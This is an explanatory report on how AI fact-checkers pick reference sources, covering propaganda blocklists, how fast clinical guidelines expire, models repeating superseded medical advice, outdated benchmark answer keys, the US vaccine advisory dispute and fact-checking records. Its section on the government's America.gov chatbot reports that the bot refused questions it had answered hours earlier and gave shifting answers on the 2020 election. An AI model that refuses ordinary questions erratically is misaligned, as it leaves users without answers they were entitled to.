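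If the problem is deliberate manipulation, developers can try excluding the sites responsible. DFRLab notes that a developer can block a site when a model searches, but that removing what a model has already learned from it requires expensive retraining. NewsGuard is sceptical of blocking because the network keeps adding new sites and its claims also appear in the sources it copies. In the ISD study, a blocklist naming only the Russian state broadcaster RT would have missed one RT article, because ChatGPT cited a repost of it on a little-known Azerbaijani site.

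GDI tested Claude with and without an exclusion list of 191 sites. The sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test is too small to show that exclusion doesn't work, since it could easily have missed a real reduction of ten percentage points. It does show that the absence of these sites from an answer's sources is not evidence that the answer is correct.

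Exclusion could help a fact-checker more than a chatbot, because a checker can reject a claim for lack of support. If state media are the only sources for the capture of Volnoye, a checker that excludes them will correctly find the claim unsupported. But it could also wrongly flag the true statement that Russia's defence ministry announced the capture, because the best evidence for that is on the excluded sites.

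If thin coverage is the problem, someone has to publish reliable pages where there are none. Alyukov and colleagues suggest more support for journalism and academic research, and want search companies to work with news organizations to fill gaps in advance. They also suggest that search engines warn users and chatbots when a query has few good results. A checker that received this warning could answer "unsure" instead of relying on whatever it found.

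A single good page can be enough for a chatbot to counter a false claim. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarized it in English. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may also greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. But journalists can't rebut 3.6 million articles a year, and a debunking usually comes after the claim has spread. Automated checkers also can't read some good coverage, because many newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' programs, while state media are usually free.

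Blocking is easier and quicker, so a developer will probably start there. It can stop a checker from counting a propaganda site as support, but the checker still needs a reliable page to show that a claim is false and not just unsupported.

### Who would keep the list

No single body keeps a complete list of such sites. NPR identified state-controlled and state-aligned media by combining five databases from the Media and Journalism Research Center (a think tank), an ISD researcher, CheckFirst, the American firm Recorded Future and the French government.

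The EU's sanctions list has legal force, and it has covered RT and Sputnik since shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Yet Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users material from these outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A sanctions list is also a poor substitute for a list of unreliable sources, because governments choose its targets for foreign policy reasons and can't add websites as fast as a propaganda network can register them.

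Maristany de las Casas proposes that AI companies form working groups to build a shared, regularly updated repository of state-attributed sources. This would save each company from doing the work alone, and the repository would classify sources by ownership, which is easier to establish than accuracy. But the companies would be helping to maintain the reference used to grade their own models. If they all used the same list, a mistaken entry would remove a site from every checker at once, and the site's owner would need a way to appeal. Wikipedia's editors, by comparison, debate their source ratings in public.

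## Clinical guidelines: how fast recommendations expire and how they are revised

Clinical guidelines are written recommendations on how doctors should diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Unlike the open web, every guideline has an overall maintainer, usually a medical society or a government agency, which appoints a panel of experts, publishes their reasoning and dates the guideline. Few references for checking medical answers are made more carefully. But medical evidence keeps changing, and most guidelines are not revised until a panel meets again.

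### From a question to a recommendation

A panel starts with a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. It might ask whether long-term antibiotics, compared with none, prevent repeat urinary infections in children. Researchers then do a systematic review, searching for every relevant study, selecting studies by criteria they set in advance, and combining the results.

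The next step is to grade how certain the evidence is. Many panels use a system called GRADE. In *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest*, for example, reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They considered bias in the studies, disagreement between them, how closely the studies matched the question, how precise the results were, and other problems such as unpublished trials.

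The panel then agrees on a recommendation by vote or consensus. At the American College of Physicians, the committee first weighs benefits against harms and considers what patients value, and it looks at cost only after finding a net benefit (ACP, 2025). Two panels can therefore read the same trials and give different advice, as US authorities now do on vaccines.

Panel members are supposed to declare their financial interests, and a panel may bar those with a conflict from voting, but practice varies widely. *A Systematic Review of Cellulitis Guidelines* scored guidelines for a common skin infection on editorial independence, which covers funders' influence and the handling of members' interests. The scores ran from 0% to 96%, though a low score may only mean that a panel didn't report what it had done.

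### What triggers a revision

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service, has tried several ways of deciding when to revise. It used to review each guideline three years after publication. NICE found this too slow for subjects such as type 2 diabetes, where new drugs kept arriving, and wasteful for subjects where nobody expected new evidence, which it moved to a "static list" reviewed every five years. A later scheme, in NICE's *Principles of the interim surveillance process and methods*, set thorough checks at four and eight years and lighter ones at two, six and ten.

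NICE now relies more on monitoring, and says its staff assess suggestions from the public, drug safety alerts and coroners' reports on preventable deaths. Since May 2024 a single board has decided which guidance to update. NICE can't monitor every subject equally closely, so its *Maintaining and updating our guideline portfolio* gives priority to those that are national priorities, have fast-moving or uncertain evidence, cost a lot, or affect health inequalities. Advice on a rare condition may therefore wait longer for an update.

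In a "living" guideline, staff search frequently for new studies and revise individual recommendations when the evidence meets a threshold they agreed on beforehand. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* reports daily searches for COVID-19 at the height of the pandemic and quarterly searches for stroke.

A conventional revision is slow even once it has begun. The World Health Organization (WHO) typically takes one to two years to produce a guideline on maternal health, according to *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations*. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a German-language lymphoma guideline whose revision began in February 2024 and was published in October 2025. During those 20 months, a checker would have had only the 2021 version to use.

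### How long recommendations last

Researchers measure how quickly guidelines expire with survival analysis, a method that doctors use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here the "death" is the appearance of evidence that calls for an update. Some recommendations are still valid when a study ends, and the method counts each of those for as long as anyone observed it. The estimated share still valid at time *t* is

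S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ),

where the product runs over the times up to *t* at which something expired, nᵢ is the number under observation just before each of those times, and dᵢ is the number that expired then. Suppose 8 of 100 recommendations expire in the first year, which leaves 92%. The panel then moves 10 of the others to a different guideline, so 82 remain under observation. If 5 of those expire in the second year, the estimate falls to 0.92 × 77/82, or 86%.

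In *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) applied the method to 17 guidelines from a US government agency. They searched for new evidence and surveyed the original panel members, 71% of whom replied. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid; the researchers reached no conclusion on the last. They estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid at 3.6 years and half at 5.8 years, and advised reviewing guidelines every three years. These estimates are imprecise because each guideline makes up about 6% of the sample.

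NICE's guidelines had a similar lifespan. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2012), in *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that 86% were still up to date after three years and that the median lifespan was five years. The three researchers, who worked at NICE, reached the opposite conclusion to Shekelle's team. They suggested longer intervals between reviews, because six out of seven reviews at three years would find no need for an update, and a way for outsiders to trigger an earlier review. Those earlier reviews would depend on somebody noticing the new evidence, and a guideline whose faults nobody had spotted would also have counted as up to date in the study.

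A fact-checker usually needs only one recommendation from a guideline. A 2014 analysis by a team in Spain covered 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. It estimated that 92% were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four.

The team counted a recommendation as outdated once a study appeared that could prompt an update, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of the advice was wrong after three years. Two-thirds of those studies changed only how good the evidence was, and new studies reversed the direction of just one recommendation, on drugs for depression. The experts also agreed poorly on which studies were important enough to count.

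Strength of evidence affects how long advice lasts. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) traced 619 recommendations from the strongest class in American cardiology guidelines to the next edition of each guideline. The panels had kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and left out 10.8%. They kept 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomized trials, 81% of those based on one trial or observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. Comparing editions can't show when a recommendation expired, and a panel may drop advice because it has become too obvious to need stating. Still, the gap between trials and opinion is large. In American and European cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024, 46% of recommendations rested on expert opinion and only 14.1% on the highest level of evidence, according to *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College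 of Cardiology*.

### Does the risk rise with age?

The simplest model of expiry gives a guideline the same risk every year, whatever its age. If half are outdated after 5.8 years, the share still valid after *t* years is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/5.8),

which gives 65% at 3.6 years. Shekelle and colleagues found 90%. To fit both of their figures, about 3% of the valid guidelines must have expired each year up to 3.6 years, and about 23% a year after that. NICE's guidelines show the same pattern, since a constant risk predicts 66% still valid at three years and the actual figure was 86%.

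On this evidence, a maintainer could leave a new guideline alone for about three years and then watch it closely. However, of the Spanish recommendations still valid at the start of each year, 8% expired in the first year, 6.8% in the second, 5.1% in the third and 4.3% in the fourth. Only a few expired each year, so the decline may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the risk rose.

Both patterns could be real. A guideline may count as outdated only after several of its recommendations have changed, which takes time even if the risk of change is constant for each one. The Spanish team also measured time from the original literature search, not from publication. If a panel takes a year to go from search to publication, about 8% of the recommendations are already out of date when the guideline is published.

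### How much is stale on an average day

The Spanish figures also imply that, on average, about 10.6% of a guideline is stale over a three-year revision cycle, if the stale share rises evenly within each year. The share starts at zero and reaches 8%, 14.3% and 18.7% at the end of the first, second and third years, so the yearly averages are 4%, 11.2% and 16.5%.

| Years between revisions | Stale just before a revision | Stale on average |
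|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 22.2% | 13.0% |

This assumes that the panel finds every stale recommendation at each revision and replaces it immediately. If the panel starts its review after three years and needs another year to publish, the four-year row applies.

If 10% of the reference is wrong, the first section's formula implies that most of a checker's objections would be mistaken once a model was right more than 90% of the time. The actual share of mistaken objections is probably lower, because most of the outdated Spanish recommendations still had the right direction. Cardiology is less reassuring, because by the time the new edition of those guidelines appeared, a checker using the old one would have had the wrong strength or direction for about one in eleven strong recommendations.

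### Living guidelines

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked the 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 living guidelines on COVID-19 from March 2020 to August 2022. NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked on unfinished trials every month. The median recommendation lasted 739 days. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days, and advice on other treatments, such as breathing support, lasted 775 days.

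After the first sign that a recommendation needed changing, NICE took an average of 29 days to publish the update or withdraw the advice. NICE changed or withdrew about 0.15% of the recommendations each day, so roughly 4.5% were awaiting a change at any time. That share is less than half the average for a three-year cycle, even though the evidence on this disease changed much faster.

However, these figures come from an emergency. More than half of the recommendations concerned the organization of services, and about 90% rested on the committee's consensus rather than on studies. NICE also counted withdrawals and small edits as expiry, so the 739-day figure doesn't measure how long the medical evidence held up.

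Other maintainers did not keep pace. Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews, published 25 living reviews on COVID-19. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found that by June 2023 the review teams had never updated 13 of the reviews and had updated only four of them more than once. The study also checked 16 of the reviews for missing trials and found that the teams had dealt with 118 trials and had overlooked or not yet reached another 119. The teams blamed lost funding, editorial delays and the return of their normal work.

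Several reviewers believed that their conclusions still held, but had no easy way to tell readers. Twenty of the 25 reviews still carried the label "living". As with Grokipedia's frozen articles, a developer choosing a reference would have had little warning, although each review at least gave the date of its last search.

### The case against frequent revision

Keeping a guideline current takes a lot of labour. The Spanish project needed 43 people and 1,171 hours to check four guidelines. They went through 39,136 references and found 951 relevant to the recommendations, all before any rewriting began. Panels that want to do this continuously often can't pay for it. The panel in *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* preferred a living guideline for high blood pressure in pregnancy but lacked sustained funding for the staff and software.

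A panel that reacts quickly may also adopt a result that later turns out to be wrong. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* examined treatments that had reduced deaths among critically ill patients in a trial at one hospital. Guidelines cited 13 of these trials that were later followed by larger trials at several hospitals. Panels initially recommended or suggested seven of the treatments based on the first trial. They have since withdrawn their support for two but still suggest the other five, even though the larger trials found no effect on deaths.

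The five that remain weaken the argument for waiting. Panels adopted them too readily, but slow revision also keeps them in place. A panel could demand more evidence before adding a treatment and still act quickly when a larger trial contradicts existing advice.

It could also save money by monitoring only the recommendations likely to change. In *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, developers of Australia's living stroke guidelines assessed their own topics, and only 16% of the assessments met all three criteria for living status: the question is a priority, the evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely. The developers called for monthly searches in only 5% of the assessments and considered yearly searches enough in 30%. Most still wanted to keep the continual process. Frequent updates also seem to increase trust, since 69% of the users surveyed in *Is it possible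 to make ‘living’ guidelines?* reported trusting the guidelines more, though the guidelines' developers reported a heavier and less predictable workload.

### Medical AI and superseded advice

A language model learns from years of medical writing, much of it based on guidelines that panels have since replaced. A few days after WHO revised its hepatitis B guideline in 2024, researchers gave GPT-4 five cases for which the 2015 and 2024 editions recommended different treatment. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports that GPT-4's answers agreed with the 2024 edition 51% of the time without access to that edition and 91% of the time with access.

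Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested eight models on 512 medical questions to which Cochrane's answer had changed. On long-term antibiotics for children's urinary infections, for instance, the verdict changed from "not enough information" in 2011 to "supported" in 2019. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so the result is better evidence that these older models lacked the relevant knowledge than that they were biased toward outdated answers.

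*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a preference. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions offered the current recommendation, a superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15%, and the two other wrong answers together only 3%, so most of its wrong answers were superseded recommendations.

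Search didn't reliably fix this. One set of research tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by about three. In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that conflicted with it. A fact-checker that searches the web faces the same problem, because old editions stay online and other pages still quote them.

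Even when a model is given the updated evidence, it can apply a revision incompletely. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98% of cases but fully included it in its advice in only 77.9%. Another model graded the answers. Two clinicians reviewed a non-random sample of 300 answers and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

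In the smallest Qwen model, which the researchers studied most closely, only 5.9% of answers contained leftover old advice. Omissions were common, including missing conditions on who should get a treatment. A checker that splits an answer into atomic claims could easily miss them. If a panel restricts a drug to patients under 65 and the model leaves out the age limit, the guideline may still support the claim that the panel recommends the drug.

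### Answer keys that reward old medicine

The tests that developers use to score medical models can also be out of date. MedGUIDE is a set of questions based on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared MedGUIDE's answers with the latest guidelines. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions, but for only 43.8% of those on the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year.

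The researchers then trained a small model on current NCCN recommendations and tested it on MedGUIDE and on their own newer test, SEER-Bench, in which models judge how far a cancer has spread.

| Test | Answer key | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER-Bench, liver cancer | current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | mostly current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer | current | 44.8% | 58.4% |
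| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | largely outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |

The model improved on every test except the one with the outdated answer key, where its score fell by almost ten points. A developer who had only that test would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

Larger models scored well on the outdated questions, but this is not entirely a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85.1% of MedGUIDE's lung cancer answer key. Even if it matched the key on every question whose answer is still current, it must have given outdated answers on at least 41% of the questions. It might recommend the same treatments to a patient, but it might also have memorized the test or found no up-to-date answer among the options.

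*From Small to Large* (2026) proposes a "refresh cycle" for medical benchmarks, with new questions on a dated schedule and a private set that models can't learn in advance. Experts would also need to check existing questions against each new guideline, which for lung cancer would mean every two or three months.

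## US vaccine recommendations: when official authorities disagree

Checking an answer key against each new guideline works only if people agree whose guideline counts. In the United States, that agreement broke down over childhood vaccines in 2025. The federal government has since rewritten much of its advice, medical societies have published their own, and a judge has blocked some of the government's changes.

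### How a recommendation used to take effect

The US Food and Drug Administration decided whether to license a new vaccine for sale. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended who should get it, on the advice of a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP).

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes the committee's work before 2025. The committee met monthly for one to two years before a vaccine was licensed. Members studied the disease, the people it affected, the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, and what doctors and the public thought about using the vaccine. Representatives of medical societies and state health departments took part, but only members voted.

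CDC directors nearly always adopted the votes, and most of the country followed the CDC. Federal law required most private insurers to pay for the vaccines on its list, and many states used the list when they set school requirements. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main US society of children's doctors, had coordinated its schedule with the CDC's since the 1990s. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) describes a Massachusetts paediatrician who had relied on the CDC for 30 years. A developer choosing a reference on vaccines could reasonably have relied on it too.

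### From one schedule to several

In February 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, took over the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of ACIP and appoints new ones |
| September 2025 | The new committee votes against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot for children under four |
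| November 2025 | The CDC rewrites its web page on vaccines and autism |
| December 2025 | The committee votes to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and the CDC agrees |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of vaccines it recommends for all children |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks the January cut and 13 of Kennedy's appointees, and sets aside the committee's votes |
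| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an executive order calling for more research and "flexibility" on vaccines |
| 2 September 2026 | Medical societies publish their own advice for the coming flu and COVID-19 season |
| 6 October 2026 | An appeals court hears the government's case for lifting the block on the appointees |

Explaining the dismissals in The Wall Street Journal, Kennedy wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. He cited a congressional inquiry from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. He also cited a 2009 inspector general's report, which found omissions in 97% of the financial disclosure forms it examined from CDC advisers.

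Those were real failings, but the evidence was old, and an incomplete form doesn't prove a conflict. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in August 2025 that conflicts on the committee had become much rarer, and that by 2024 about 5% of members declared one.

Kennedy was right that trust had fallen, at least among some Americans. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* cites an October 2025 survey in which 78% of Republicans said the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shot outweighed its risks, down from 91% in 2016. The survey can't show whether the old committee or activists like Kennedy caused the decline.

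The AAP and other medical groups sued, objecting mainly to how Kennedy had chosen the new members, and Judge Brian Murphy largely agreed. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy found a breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership on such panels, and called Kennedy's picks "distinctly unqualified". The administration appealed only the block on appointees, arguing that it had left the committee unable to meet, and did not challenge the parts of the order on the schedule and the votes. Some of the appeals judges also had doubts about the block, and their chief judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed it.

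By the October hearing, the committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Landi (2026) reports in *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags* that the societies issued their advice for the 2026–27 season to fill the gap. The AAP also publishes a full childhood schedule, which it says it bases on continuing review of the latest data (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026, *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule*).

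States have divided too. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice, and several northeastern states set up a similar group. By October 2026, New York and Vermont had joined more than a dozen other states in a separate lawsuit against the changes, according to Viral Truths, a website that collects vaccine news. The health insurers' trade association said that until the end of 2026 its members would cover every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025.

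### The CDC's page on autism

Until November 2025, the CDC said on its website that studies had found no connection between vaccines and autism. It then changed the text to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

An HHS spokesman told Axios (2025) that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Kennedy had personally ordered the change, and a critic quoted in POZ, a health magazine, said nobody consulted the CDC's own group on developmental disabilities. KFF Health News reports that leading autism organizations condemned the new page, as did Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote had helped confirm Kennedy.

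The CDC's new argument would rule out almost any statement that one thing doesn't cause another, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only how large it could be. During Kennedy's confirmation hearing, Cassidy cited an analysis of 1.25 million children that estimated the odds of autism after vaccination at 0.99 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.06). The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an increase in the odds of much more than 6%.

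The page's defenders have a better argument about the word "infant", because much of the research is on the MMR shot, and American children get their first dose at 12 months or later. But in July 2025 Danish researchers published a study of 1.2 million children that covered vaccines containing aluminium, which babies get much earlier, and found no increase in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

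The rewritten page also contradicted itself. It kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. According to a note lower down, the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Cassidy. As with Wikipedia's contradictions, a checker's verdict would depend on whether it retrieved the heading or the paragraph below it.

Members of the public can ask HHS to correct its information. Larson (2025), who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, did so within days and listed the statements she considered false. HHS decides such requests itself, so her complaint went to the department whose head had ordered the text.

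### One claim on three dates

Suppose a model writes, "Every healthy newborn should get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth." The CDC recommended this for decades. After the committee's vote in December 2025, the CDC advised parents to decide with a doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The AAP kept recommending the birth dose for every healthy baby. Murphy's order in March 2026 set the vote aside, which should have restored the CDC's earlier advice.

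| Date of check | CDC alone | AAP alone | Both, with a "contested" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | supported | supported | supported |
| 1 February 2026 | unsupported | supported | contested |
| 1 April 2026 | supported, if the checker's copy reflects the ruling | supported | supported |

A developer who trained a model on the CDC's current advice would have rewarded this sentence in November, penalized it in February and rewarded it again in April. The switch back came from a judge's ruling on how Kennedy chose the committee, not on hepatitis. A checker still using a February snapshot in April would have kept penalizing the sentence. Someone repeating the check in the autumn would have to look up the CDC's position again, because the administration was working to carry out Trump's August order.

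Using only the AAP's recommendations gives a stable verdict, but that stability isn't evidence that the verdict is accurate. Relying on the AAP alone would also mislead a user who wanted to know what the federal government recommended in February.

A "contested" verdict is more informative, but developers have to decide how it affects the score. Under FactBench's rule for undecidable claims, the model would lose half a point for repeating the AAP's advice. Developers must also decide which organizations can make a claim contested. The American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative group, has a name very similar to the AAP's, and a program that counted any group with a medical-sounding name as an authority could find a dispute about almost anything.

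Rewriting the claim to say who recommended what, and when, would often be better. "On 1 February 2026 the AAP recommended hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every healthy baby" is true, and so is the statement that the CDC did not. Each has one correct verdict, which will not change. But a parent who asks whether to vaccinate a baby wants advice, which these statements don't provide.

### Facts and recommendations

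A mother can pass hepatitis B to her baby during birth, and about 90% of babies infected then develop a lifelong infection. A vaccine dose soon after birth prevents most of these infections. Tests on pregnant women miss some cases, and a baby can also catch the virus from someone else in the household.

Two panels can agree on all of this and still give different advice. Suppose both accept that vaccinating a million babies whose mothers tested negative would prevent ten lifelong infections (an invented figure). One panel may think ten infections justify a routine dose for every baby, because the vaccine is very safe. The other may think the risk is so small that each family should decide. More research could change the estimate, but it could not determine how much weight to give parents' choice.

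The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Supporters of the December vote stressed that babies of uninfected mothers faced little risk. Medical societies replied that infections among American children and teenagers had fallen by about 99% since the country began vaccinating all infants in 1991. That decline is strong evidence for vaccinating children against hepatitis B, but weaker evidence for doing it on the first day of life, because later doses and better testing of mothers also contributed.

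A "contested" verdict suits the recommendation because informed bodies can weigh the same benefits and risks differently. It would be misleading for the claim about autism. The CDC and the medical societies disagree about that claim too, but the dispute is over a biological fact, and the large studies have consistent results. If a checker marked a claim contested whenever a government agency disputed it, any government could remove a fact from the checker's list of settled facts by editing a web page.

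### America.gov and the 37 questions

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". The administration built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. She found that it got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A chatbot that uses only the government's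 own pages can't offer much of a second opinion on the government's advice, and a fact-checker that relies on the same pages will confirm any error they contain.

Official sources can also contradict the officials in charge of them. Trump had claimed in August that the country required "72 jabs" for children. When Legum asked America.gov about this, the chatbot replied that there was no such requirement and that the CDC only provides guidance for clinicians. It added that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which examined the chatbot's first day, found that it generally gave evidence-based answers even when government records contradicted the president. One likely reason is that different people maintain different government records.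 For example, statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile the inflation figures, which Kennedy does not control.

The chatbot's answers were less stable than the records behind them. Legum found that on launch day it answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused in the afternoon and was answering similar questions again by evening. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the first day the chatbot said federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. Asked the same question on the second day, it said it did not analyse past elections. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers while others got refusals.

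This instability limits what anyone can conclude from Gounder's 37 questions, since the chatbot might have answered some of them differently a day later. It also suggests that developers who want to use government records as a reference should read them directly.

### Why developers trust government domains

A developer can approve every government website with one line of code. The domain registry has already verified who owns the addresses, the pages are free to read, and many of their writers are experts. If an answer is wrong, the developer can say it followed official guidance. Niwa and colleagues put government bodies first in their list of permitted domains for similar reasons, and Consumer Reports advises people to tell chatbots to rely on medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals.

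This shortcut worked well for American vaccine advice for decades. But a web address identifies the publisher, and the CDC's pages had been reliable because of the process behind them. In 2025 that process changed, under the same web address. The change was easier to make than the takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia because Kennedy already had legal authority over the agency.

Blocking cdc.gov entirely would be crude, since the site also holds outbreak reports, travel advice and decades of data. Wikipedia's editors rate some sources by subject and period, and a developer could likewise treat the CDC's vaccine pages differently starting in June 2025. But someone would have to choose and defend that date, and people who support Kennedy's changes would see the choice as political.

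They could also object that the developer has no right to overrule an elected government. Voters chose Trump, and the Senate confirmed Kennedy. Vaccine recommendations affect public spending, insurance premiums and school rules. ACIP was only ever an advisory committee. The AAP is unelected and has interests of its own, and Kennedy has pointed out that its corporate donors include vaccine manufacturers.

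This is a good argument about recommendations. Someone has to decide how much small risks matter and how much to leave to parents, and expertise in immunology doesn't settle either question. But elected governments must also follow laws that earlier ones passed, and Murphy based his ruling on one of those laws, without holding that scientists should outrank ministers.

The argument is much weaker for questions of fact. An election can give a government the right to decide what it recommends, so the CDC's schedule, when in force, is the best possible source on what the CDC recommends. But how often vaccinated children develop autism doesn't depend on who wins an election, and on that question the CDC's page is only as reliable as the studies behind it.

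## Fact-checking organizations: standards, funding and mistakes

An automated checker that uses a government page or an encyclopedia article has to work out what it implies about a claim. Fact-checking organizations have already done that work for some claims. Their journalists pick a circulating statement, research it and publish a verdict, which the checker can copy if the statement matches the claim.

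PolitiFact has rated American politicians' statements since 2007. Its six ratings are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, the last for claims that are ridiculous as well as false. Susca's *PolitiFact*, a 2023 review by an outside assessor, includes the organization's account of its procedure. The reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor. That editor and two others then discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements. The three editors decide the rating by majority vote. They judge a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, so later evidence can make a verdict outdated.

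### How a verdict becomes a record

Many fact-checkers add a short block of code called ClaimReview to each article. Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, belonged to the small group that developed the idea in 2015, according to Poynter (2025), the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact. The code puts the main points of a fact-check into labelled fields, which a program can read without interpreting the article. For one PolitiFact verdict from November 2023, the main fields would look roughly like this:

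| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Because of our economic policies we now are reducing inflation." |
| Speaker | Kamala Harris, then US vice president |
| Fact-checker | PolitiFact |
| Rating | Mostly False |

The rating applies to the whole sentence, although inflation was falling and PolitiFact objected only to Harris's explanation, because the biggest cause was the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. If a model writes that US inflation was falling in late 2023, a checker that looks for the most similar record could find this one and flag a true claim. Splitting answers into atomic claims makes this mistake more likely, because it separates the true part of such a sentence from the part that led to the rating.

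Poynter reports that publishers have tagged more than 250,000 fact-checks in this way. These cover only a tiny share of the claims a model might make. Most statements are never fact-checked, so a missing record is little evidence of whether a claim is true.

### What Google removed and what it kept

For about ten years, Google's search results could show the claim, the verdict and the fact-checker's name alongside the link to a fact-check. In June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it was phasing out several such displays because people seldom used them and they no longer added much. The British charity Full Fact objected in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that the plain results leave out the verdict and could mislead people. According to reporting under EU law that Full Fact cited, people in the EU had seen fact-checks 120 million times in six months of 2024.

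Google told the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which Poynter runs, that the change affected "a very small percentage of results" and had no impact on traffic to the articles. The two sides' figures can both be true, because a very small percentage of the billions of searches Google answers each day is still a large number.

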